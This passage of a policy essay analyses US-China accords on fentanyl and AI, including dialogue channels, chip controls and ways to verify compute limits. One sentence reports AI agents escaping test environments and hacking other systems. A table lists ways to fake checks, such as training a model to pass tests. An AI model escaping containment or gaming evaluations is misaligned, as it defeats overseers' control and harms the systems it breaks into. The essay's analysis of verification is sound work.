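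The Soviet threat probably explains why both governments wanted the opening, but after two decades of hostility, small steps helped each discover that the other wanted it too. The same steps had much less chance of working without a common enemy. At the Bandung conference in April 1955, a case that Goldstein and Freeman also study, Zhou said that China did not want war with the United States and was willing to negotiate. China released 11 captured American airmen that summer. The talks that followed produced one agreement, on letting civilians go home. The failure to reciprocate was mainly American on that occasion, since the State Department refused in 1956 to let American journalists accept Chinese invitations to visit.

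### Fentanyl under tariffs

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that doctors use as a painkiller and that traffickers began selling widely in the United States in the 2010s. According to *Illicit Fentanyl And China's Role*, a Congressional Research Service analysis (Barrios and Senger, 2026), China was the source of 97 percent of the high-purity fentanyl that American authorities seized from shipments to the United States in 2016 and 2017. China had banned many kinds of fentanyl one by one, but chemists could alter the molecule slightly and sell a new drug that was not yet on the list. They could make thousands of these variants.

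At a dinner in Buenos Aires on 1 December 2018, Xi promised Trump that China would control all fentanyl-related substances as a class, and Trump agreed to postpone a tariff increase on $200 billion of Chinese goods. China announced the class control on 1 April 2019, and it took effect on 1 May. Nine days later, after trade talks broke down, Trump raised the tariffs anyway. In August he complained that Xi had not stopped the fentanyl sales.

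China kept the control in place. The State Department reported in 2025 that since 2019 almost no fentanyl had been detected entering the United States directly from China. This is one of the clearest cases of a kept promise in the record. But the promise covered only one class of drugs, and the trade shifted to precursors, the chemicals Mexican criminal groups use to make fentanyl. Chinese firms became the main suppliers of these chemicals, most of which were legal to sell.

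Cooperation between the police forces was much less durable than the law. In May 2020 the United States put the Chinese police ministry's Institute of Forensic Science on the Entity List, over alleged abuses against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. China complained that the United States was asking for help with drug control while sanctioning an institute that tested drugs. By July 2022 cooperation appeared "to have waned", according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2022). China formally suspended the cooperation the next month, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

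Each government could see itself as the one answering a provocation. Washington regarded the listing as a human rights matter, separate from drugs, while Beijing saw it as a penalty on an agency that was helping the Americans. The political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued that the same problem helped end détente between Washington and Moscow, because each side thought the other was taking advantage of its restraint.

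The United States removed the institute from the list in November 2023, when Biden and Xi met in California, and cooperation resumed. A joint working group met in Beijing in January 2024, and that September China imposed controls on three more precursors. Washington gave up fairly little by delisting the institute, since it could reverse the decision at any time, although human rights advocates criticised the move. The delisting worked because it removed a specific complaint Beijing had made for three years.

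Trump returned to pressure in February 2025, when he put a 10 percent tariff on Chinese goods over fentanyl. He doubled it in March. China published a long account of its drug controls, and its foreign minister complained that the United States was answering goodwill with tariffs, as reported in Fortune's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S* (2026). China also retaliated with its own tariffs and, more effectively, with restrictions on rare earths.

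When the two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, Trump cut the fentanyl tariff back to 10 percent and Xi agreed to tighten controls on precursors. In November China began requiring permits to export 13 chemicals to the United States, Mexico and Canada. It added three more in May 2026 and two in September, for a total of 18. Fortune notes that the November and May steps followed meetings between the presidents. The September step came just before another meeting.

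The permits are weaker than the 2019 control in two ways. China lists the precursors one at a time, so traffickers can look for a substitute, as they did with fentanyl before 2019. The rule also applies to only three destinations, so a buyer could try to route a shipment through a fourth country. Banning whole families of precursors would be difficult, however, because many have ordinary industrial uses.

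American deaths from synthetic opioids fell by 52 percent, from 77,695 in the year to June 2023 to about 37,393 in 2025. The renewed cooperation cannot have started the decline, because the yearly total peaked five months before cooperation resumed. In written testimony to the House, Liu (2026) cites a 2026 article in *Science* on whether the illegal trade had suffered a supply shock. Chinese enforcement and events in Mexico could both have contributed to such a shock, and better treatment and fewer users may also explain part of the fall.

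### Fourteen accords compared

The table adds the fentanyl deals of 2018–19 and 2023 to the twelve accords already discussed. Some of the steps before signing were concessions in the negotiation itself.

| Accord | US step in the year before | Chinese step in the year before | Costly or reversible? | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972: Shanghai Communiqué | Ended most of the trade embargo; announced Nixon's visit | Invited table tennis team; received Kissinger | Politically costly for both leaders | Both still cite it |
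| 1979: diplomatic relations | Agreed to end defence treaty with Taiwan | Stopped insisting that arms sales end first | Very costly; hard to reverse | Unbroken since |
| 1982: Taiwan arms sales | Refused Taiwan an advanced fighter | Offered Taiwan terms for peaceful reunification | Both reversible | About ten years, until the F-16 sale |
| 1994: missile exports | Sanctions; separated trade status from human rights | None clear | Sanctions reversible | Complete missiles: still holding; parts: not |
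| 1996–97: nuclear exports | Waived sanctions; offered reactor trade | New export rules; cancelled Iranian plant | Chinese steps costly | Iran: largely held; Pakistan: disputed |
| 1998: maritime talks | Hosted Jiang's state visit | Released dissident Wei Jingsheng | Cheap | Still in force, with suspensions |
| 2000: missile exports | Granted permanent normal trade status | Resumed arms control talks | US law hard to reverse | Reported breaches within months |
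| 2004: end-use visits | Settled dispute over reactor technology | Same | Cheap | Still in use after long delays |
| 2008: defence telephone link | Defence secretary visited Beijing | Agreed in principle; refused a US carrier entry to Hong Kong | Cheap | In place; calls refused |
| 2014: military encounters | Invited China to a naval exercise | Took part; backed a regional code for ships | Reversible; US withdrew a later invitation | In force; surge in risky intercepts 2021–23 |
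| 2015: commercial hacking | Threatened sanctions | Sent security chief to negotiate | Threat reversible | Perhaps one to three years |
| 2018–19: fentanyl as a class | Tariffs, then a postponed rise | Existing controls on single drugs | Postponement reversed in May 2019 | Still in force |
| 2023: drug cooperation | Sent cabinet members; delisted police institute | Reopened high-level talks | Reversible | Three years so far |
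| 2025: precursors and rare earths | Fentanyl tariffs | More precursor controls; rare-earth restrictions | Both reversible | Runs to 10 January 2027 |

Before the accords of 1972, 1979, 1996–97 and 2000, at least one government took a step that was politically difficult or hard to undo. The first two accords still stand, and most of the 1996–97 promises held, but the missile pledge of 2000 did not. One likely reason is that Congress granted China permanent trade status to bring it into the World Trade Organization, not to reward restraint on missiles, so Beijing would not lose that status by exporting missile parts. This is an example of Yoder's problem of the unclear issue, and it suggests that even a politically difficult step does little to secure a promise on a different issue.

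The steps that came before the maritime talks, the end-use visits and the telephone link were easy to take. All three arrangements still exist, partly because they require little, but each has failed at some point when one government found it inconvenient. So how long an accord stays in force is, by itself, a poor measure of how good the earlier signals were.

The table also leaves out gestures that produced no accord, like most of Zhou's in the 1950s, so it makes signals look more successful than they are. A fair test would start with every friendly step either government took and count how many led to an accord. The event studies come closest to this, and they found some reciprocity but not much.

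### Good faith or fear?

China took several steps in response to threats. It signed the hacking pledge to avoid sanctions and promised the class control on fentanyl to postpone a tariff. Goldstein and Freeman found that hostility did not bring cooperation, which seems to imply that such promises would be rare. But a tariff that comes with an offer to lift it is different from simple hostility. Yoder notes that a threat works only if the target believes that complying will end the danger.

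China kept its fentanyl controls after the reward for them had ended, but it did not keep its hacking pledge for long after being rewarded for it. This is probably because the two promises required different things. Controlling a class of drugs took one public legal act, which ordinary officials then enforced. Repealing the law would have been conspicuous and of little benefit to Beijing, so bureaucratic inertia helped keep it in place. The hacking pledge required intelligence officers to refrain every day, in secret, from something useful. When China suspended drug cooperation in 2022, it stopped the meetings but left the law in place, which fits the same explanation.

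A legal act is not always enough. China's 2002 missile export rules were also law, but missile parts continued to leak out. Fentanyl was an easier case because the Chinese state had no military use for the trade and no close partner that wanted the drug, as Pakistan had wanted missile parts.

A government's actions after a threat has gone show most clearly whether it was acting from good faith or fear. A partial test came on 20 February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs by six votes to three (Popli 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Most of Trump's Tariffs Are Illegal*). The fentanyl tariff was among them, but China did not cancel its side of the Busan exchange, and it added five more chemicals over the next seven months.

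Police cooperation also continued. In May 2026 American officials gave China information about two suspects, and in August Chinese police arrested 21 people in a joint case with the FBI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). The case involved chemicals for synthetic cannabinoids, not fentanyl. Another case that ended in convictions that August had begun with an American tip in 2023, so the cooperation is real but slow. These are Chinese accounts, though the United States could easily have contradicted a claim about the FBI.

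But the threat had not entirely gone. The administration kept imposing tariffs by other legal means (Kurtzleben, *Trump administration employs new legal paths for tariffs after Supreme Court defeat*, 2026). In August, members of Congress reintroduced a bill to sanction Chinese suppliers, as well as ships and ports that knowingly or recklessly help them (News On AIR, *US lawmakers tighten China-linked fentanyl networks by reintroducing bill*, 2026). China also had other reasons to want a calm year, including the prospect of looser chip controls and fewer arms sales to Taiwan. Its 2026 steps are therefore some evidence that it will cooperate without that particular tariff, but little evidence of what it would do under no pressure at all.

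American restraint in 2026 is just as hard to interpret. Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026) that Trump had held back new export controls and delayed shows of support for Taiwan. She called the result a "tactical truce" that both governments were using to prepare for the next round of competition. Chinese officials expected Washington to return to competition eventually. In the same collection, Su Liuqiang, a Shanghai scholar, complained that China might satisfy American requests on purchases, rare earths and fentanyl and get little of what it wanted in return.

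Friendly language at summits did not resolve this. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed at their summit to build a relationship of "constructive strategic stability". *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* (Rust, 2026) considers it notable that the United States accepted a Chinese concept. But the phrase does not oblige Washington to give up the actions Beijing calls provocative, or Beijing to stop suspending talks in protest. Clinton and Jiang's 1998 summit was similarly friendly, and it produced the unverifiable promise on missile targeting.

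The Busan exchange expires on 10 January 2027. If the presidents let it lapse and China still keeps the 18 permit requirements, that will be better evidence of good faith than anything China did while the exchange was in force.

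## What have the two governments agreed on AI so far?

The United States and China have agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, that their officials should hold a dialogue on AI, and that they should have a channel for AI incidents. An AI incident is a malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected action of an AI system that causes or threatens serious harm. The two governments have not published their own definition. All three commitments are political, and none limits what either country may build. American officials have also described understandings that do not appear in any text from both governments, including one in November 2026 on military decisions.

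| Date and place | In both governments' accounts | Reported by one side only |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Woodside | Government talks on AI | Nothing significant |
| May 2024, Geneva | The talks were "constructive" | Each side's complaints about the other |
| November 2024, Lima | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons; caution with military AI | Nothing significant |
| May 2026, Beijing | A government dialogue on AI | US: a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state groups |
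| September 2026, Washington | The dialogue; a channel for AI incidents | US: both countries will say "super intelligence" |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | No new AI commitment | US: "guardrails"; humans involved in military decisions |

### One day in Geneva

At their summit in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would talk about AI and resume military talks. They did not promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and nuclear command, although newspapers had speculated that they would. China-US Focus notes that agreeing to talk about AI was a small step, since both governments had just taken part in the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain.

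The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The talks took six months to arrange and lasted one day. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which included senior officials working on AI safety and critical technologies. The head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's North America department led the Chinese team, with support from the science and industry ministries, the planning agency and the internet regulator. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had seen earlier climate talks. The Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

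The mismatch affected what each side raised. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry, which a diplomat responsible for the whole relationship could hardly have left out.

Both sides called the meeting "constructive" but issued no joint statement and announced no results (Xu and Yang, 2024, China Daily). After Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing in August 2024, China's account of the visit pointed to a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. No second round took place under Biden. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it "remarkable" that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue.

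### What the Lima statement covers

The two governments had meanwhile started and stopped separate talks on nuclear weapons. On 6 November 2023 Mallory Stewart of the State Department and Sun Xiaobo of the Chinese Foreign Ministry met in Washington for the first such consultation in almost five years. The Americans asked China to be more open about its nuclear build-up and suggested practical steps such as notice of missile launches. They later complained that China had given no substantive answer. China wanted a treaty in which the five recognised nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other, but the United States did not take up the proposal. On 17 July 2024 China announced that it had suspended discussion of another round because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

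Four months later, on 16 November, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru. According to the two governments' separately published accounts, the leaders affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for a prudent and responsible approach to military AI.

The United States had wanted this commitment from China for some time. It had adopted a similar policy for its own forces in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to do the same.

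The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is one step among several. Before that decision, satellites and radar may indicate an attack, someone has to judge whether the warning is real, and planners have to give the leader a choice of targets. Afterwards, a communications system has to carry the order to the forces. Under the Lima wording, either country could hand every other step to software.

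An incident from September 1983 illustrates the gap. A Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were approaching, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov had no power to launch weapons, only to assess the warning and pass it up the chain of command, so a country could replace someone like him with an AI model and still comply with the Lima agreement.

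American policy since 2022 is broader than what the two presidents agreed at Lima. It keeps a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, which includes much of the work on warnings and on transmitting orders. The presidents did not use that wording at Lima, and they did not address conventional weapons or AI-assisted cyber attacks on each other's nuclear command systems.

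Targeting is another gap. If a system recommends one response and the leader has ten minutes to consider it, the leader remains in control but may do little more than approve it. Negotiators would find this hard to regulate because the same software could also give a leader more time by analysing information faster.

The two governments probably gave up little by making this commitment, since few leaders would want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. Still, it gave negotiators a starting point for discussing warning and targeting. But China had already suspended the nuclear talks, an obvious place for that discussion.

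### Mythos and the May summit

Donald Trump returned to office in 2025 opposed to most limits on AI. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave access only to selected organisations. That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Federal Reserve chairman met the heads of large American banks to warn them about the risk. In June an executive order began to set up a classified process for evaluating models, mainly for cyber risks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the process voluntary, contested and incomplete.

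Mythos probably made talks with China easier for the administration to justify. Officials who disliked regulating AI companies could still worry about a criminal group getting such a model, and China had reason to worry about that too.

Describing the Beijing summit, Bessent said on 14 May that the two governments would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He added that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead over China, and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails.

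China's Foreign Ministry announced a more modest result: the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Bessent counted the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements. The two accounts are compatible, but China had announced a dialogue, while Bessent was already describing what it would produce. China's list of results from the next summit, in September, mentions the dialogue but no protocol.

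### Two accounts of the September summit

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York on 20 September, four days before Xi's main meeting with Trump in Washington. They met to discuss trade and also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

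For a few days it was unclear whether China had accepted. On 21 September Stanciuc reported that Beijing had not said whether it had, but the same day the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported that Bessent had told CNBC the two sides had already agreed on a hotline or "incident line" (*美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题*, 2026).

The presidents seemed to disagree about AI when they met. Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

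On 26 September both governments published accounts of the summit that included the dialogue and the incident channel. The accounts differ in many places, but their AI passages use almost the same words, so officials probably negotiated that language together, as they did for the 2015 pledge on hacking. In both versions the purpose of the dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits".

The small differences are easy to see when Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, is read beside Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026):

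| Point | White House | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | The sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. China's text uses "AI" throughout, and Chinese state media also used the term in November, so it is doubtful that China agreed to change its own usage.

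The two texts probably cover the same events, because the Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general. Researchers normally use the word for a future system far more capable than any human. By that definition, an "SI incident" would be much rarer than an "AI incident", and perhaps nothing so far would qualify. Either government could use the difference in wording as an excuse not to report something.

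The two governments also emphasised different purposes. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The September text does not commit the United States to global governance, so his warning may have been aimed mainly at Americans who feared that it did.

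CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. Analysts still thought the steps mattered because working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### Guardrails without a text

Bessent raised expectations again in a New York speech on 10 November, saying that the coming Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports his warning that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

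Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails", which could mean something different, and there is no text to settle the matter. The same day, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two positions are consistent if he wanted a private arrangement with China and no wider regime.

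Bessent gave more detail on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the understanding from a single interview:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

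The first version would be a drastic change. Both countries' warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a person would often be too slow, and a rule covering "any" decision would seem to forbid that. The second version would allow these guns, provided that firing one is not a "major" action. The third would restrict hardly anything, since a general could approve an offensive and then let software choose every target, and it is presumably close to what both militaries do already.

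China's published account contains none of the three. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. Xinhua attributes these calls to Xi alone, but writes in the same account that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship. Chinese officials choose such phrases carefully, so the difference is probably deliberate.

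Voice of America reported that the understanding appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Xi may have agreed to Bessent's rule in private and not wanted it published, or Bessent may have taken Xi's familiar remark about human control and applied it to military decisions himself. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. It is even weaker than Xi's 2015 remark about the Spratly Islands, which he made in public. If China used an autonomous weapon, the United States would have no Chinese statement of the rule to cite.

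### The November round and the missing rulebook

It is unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen to discuss AI, and both he and Xi were there. But neither Xinhua's account of the presidents' meeting nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview the next day mentions a session of the dialogue. China did publicise a comparable meeting on trade, with its Commerce Ministry announcing on 19 November that the new Board of Trade had met for the first time six days earlier, by video. Officials may have discussed AI informally in Shenzhen and counted that as the promised exchange.

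Neither government has clearly announced a permanent leader for the dialogue. Bessent and He led the New York talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry described the talks as the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". That probably explains why both September texts promise a "next" exchange.

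This arrangement solves one problem from Geneva. The two leaders of the talks now have similar rank and direct access to their presidents, and they meet often enough to make progress on a subject. But both are economic officials, and the account of the New York talks mentions no military delegation, even though Bessent's most important claim concerns military decisions.

Running the dialogue through trade talks also ties it to trade disputes. If the trade truce collapses in January, the two men may stop meeting. But each country has more to lose by walking out of talks that also cover tariffs and farm exports. The Geneva talks were easy to abandon partly because nothing else depended on them.

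The incident channel has even less public detail. The American proposal in September covered incidents serious enough to threaten national security, but the White House did not define "incident" in its fact sheet. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which events would trigger the channel or what each side would have to report. As of 17 November, no public statement had specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

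These gaps would matter in a real incident. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. If an American agent did that to a Chinese company, the United States might have to decide within hours whether it owed China a warning. Officials would first have to learn about the incident from the developer and then judge whether it was serious enough to report. Bessent expects each side to report incidents involving its own models. A country using the channel would therefore often be admitting its own failure, which is harder than complaining about another country's.

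China would also have to decide which agency should answer. Asia Society lists many Chinese bodies with a stake in AI, including the internet regulator, several ministries, the police, the intelligence service and the army. None has clear authority to evaluate risks from frontier AI. The American side is divided too, with several agencies competing to lead. The military hotlines have shown that a working line is of little use if the person who answers has no permission to talk, and the two governments have not named who would answer on AI.

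### Renting chips abroad

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met. It requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Earlier controls concentrated on shipping chips to China, so Chinese developers could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad and use them over the internet.

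The harm to China could be large. Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November that the developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. The rule requires licences rather than banning all such use, so Moonshot may keep some access.

American officials treat chip controls as protection. Bessent argued that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. He said the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". He also played down the harm to China, saying it could still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 under licence but had ordered few because it was trying to build its own chips.

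China sees the controls as an attempt to hold back its companies, and its officials have raised them repeatedly, including in Geneva. In Beijing's view, the United States is asking to be warned of Chinese accidents while cutting off the computing power Chinese developers need. The two governments had a similar disagreement over whether the 2020 sanctions on a Chinese police institute were separate from cooperation on fentanyl.

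The rule does not break any published AI commitment, because the two governments' AI texts do not mention chips. The Americans had deliberately kept chips out of the September talks, which made an agreement easier to reach but left China's main grievance about AI undiscussed there. Bessent's Treasury runs the talks, while the Commerce Department is responsible for the chip rules, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has disagreed with Bessent about those rules. Bessent may therefore have little to offer even if China raises chips.

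CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the new curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington to test the détente. Tighter controls should make China more interested in the dialogue if Bessent was right in May that it wants guardrails because it is behind, but less cooperative if Chinese officials mean what they have argued since Geneva. Xi still called for closer communication on AI safety three days after Commerce announced the rule, which is mild evidence for Bessent's view, though hosting a summit also gave Xi a reason to sound cooperative. He and Trump expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before the trade truce expires.

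## What could be checked in an AI agreement?

The AI texts the two governments have published include no way to check whether either side keeps to them. A foreign government can already find most very large data centres by satellite. It can also download and test any model whose developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But it cannot yet confirm what a data centre has been computing, which it would need to do to check a limit on building frontier models.

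| What a state might check | Evidence | Who holds it | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre buildings and power use | Satellite images; electricity records | Satellite owners; power companies | Build underground; pose as a factory or cryptocurrency mine |
| Chip sales and locations | Sales and shipping papers; signals from the chips | Chip makers, distributors, owners | Forged papers; dummy servers; faster data lines |
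| Large training runs | Logs, saved copies of the model, power readings | Developers and cloud companies | False logs; a second, secret data centre |
| Test results before release | Scores; the model itself | Developers; some outside testers | Submit a different model; train it to pass |
| Published weights | The files | Anyone | Publish a weak model and keep a strong one |
| Military use | Exercises, wreckage, intelligence | Armed forces | Put a person at the controls during a visit |

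### Finding data centres and chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres with 10,000 or more H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers or large chillers look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. The conclusion rests on a test in which image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. Smaller sites are harder to identify because a site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

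This was one test with public images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But the test also assumed that nobody was hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Electricity records would help, because data centres draw steady power day and night. But cryptocurrency mines do too, and a foreign government would need the power company's cooperation to get the records.

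Chips are easier to follow from the factory than to find later. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the special memory they need. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

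A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains how the US Bureau of Industry and Security could set one up for American exports. The bureau could then pick serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Sending in chips this way would be new, but data centres already replace faulty chips routinely. A registry for an agreement with China would also have to cover chips that China makes itself.

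Chips can also help to prove where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. Internet traffic is slower than that in practice, and if the checker allows for ordinary delays, a smuggler with a fast private line can make a distant chip look close. A smuggler could also take over the server, and the method does not work while a chip is unplugged in a crate.

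Engineers have built a basic location check for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to require some form of location check on exported AI chips.

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but expensive, and it can still fail. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers, because the real servers had already gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. An inspector can guard against dummies by switching the machines on, but an inspection, like the end-use visits in China, shows only what is there that day.

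### What did the chips compute?

A government that has found every chip still doesn't know what the chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to find out, which they call layers because each could catch what another missed:

- security features inside AI chips that sign a record of what they ran
- devices that tap the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work
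- sensors that measure power use, combined with trusted computers that rerun part of the declared work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- each country's own intelligence.

The last three use methods that already exist. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed more than 1,200 for Gemini, so a secret project to build such a model would once have involved many people who might talk. A government could reduce the risk of leaks by using a small, carefully vetted team, which becomes easier as AI does more of the work. A Chinese engineer who reported a state project to the Americans would also take an enormous personal risk.

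The three technical layers need more development. Some AI chips already have security features that could sign records, but hackers have often broken similar features. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's. China would also have to trust features that an American company designed. External taps and sensors avoid some of these problems, but the two countries might need millions of them, and each side would want proof that the other's devices were not spying on it.

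An inspector could check a training run using the developer's records. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, along with the data used between them. The inspector would pick some intervals at random, rerun them on a trusted computer and check that the results roughly match the saved copies. If the records for 5 percent of the intervals were false and the inspector reran 50 intervals, the chance of finding at least one false record would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. However, a developer may be able to construct false records that pass a rerun, and researchers are still working on tests to catch them.

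A true record of one training run also does not rule out a second run somewhere else. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose the method with the lowest chance of detection. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching a false record at a known data centre but a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a government that wants to cheat will build a hidden one. Its chance of being caught is then about 20 percent.

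*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) focuses on how a government could prove what its computers did without revealing the AI model. The government's hardware would produce a short code for each piece of data and software it used, and any change to a piece would change its code. Later, the government would bring the originals to a neutral data centre that the two countries had built and guarded together. Computers there would confirm that the originals matched the codes, run the other side's tests, and release only the results. This would ease the trade-off between transparency and security that has limited other inspections.

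Harack and colleagues judged that in 2025 governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort. The neutral data centre is still a proposal, and it would not detect hidden chips, so each country would still need its own intelligence to find them.

The governments that negotiated nuclear arms control owned the weapons, but companies own most of the chips, models and records that an AI agreement would cover, and they keep many of them secret even from their own governments. Washington would therefore need the power to demand this information before it could promise Beijing anything about it. Some companies are becoming more open. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how the company divides its computing power, and said it planned to give outside evaluators access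 similar to that of its own risk assessors. But a voluntary arrangement with evaluators the company chooses gives a foreign government little assurance.

Private ownership also makes it harder to assign blame. If inspectors found an illegal training run at a Chinese company, they would still have to decide whether Beijing had approved it. American officials have had the same difficulty with Chinese missile parts and hackers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments and cloud companies to report violations on their own territory or equipment. Failure to report would then be some evidence of complicity.

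### A limit of 10²⁶ operations

Many proposals would limit compute, the quantity of calculation used to train a model, because it requires physical chips that somebody can count. The number of chips a training run needs is

chips = operations ÷ (speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × seconds).

A run of 10²⁶ operations that lasts 100 days needs about 29,000 chips, if each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second (about the speed of an H100) and works at 40 percent of that speed.

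Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less calculation. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, the requirement falls quickly:

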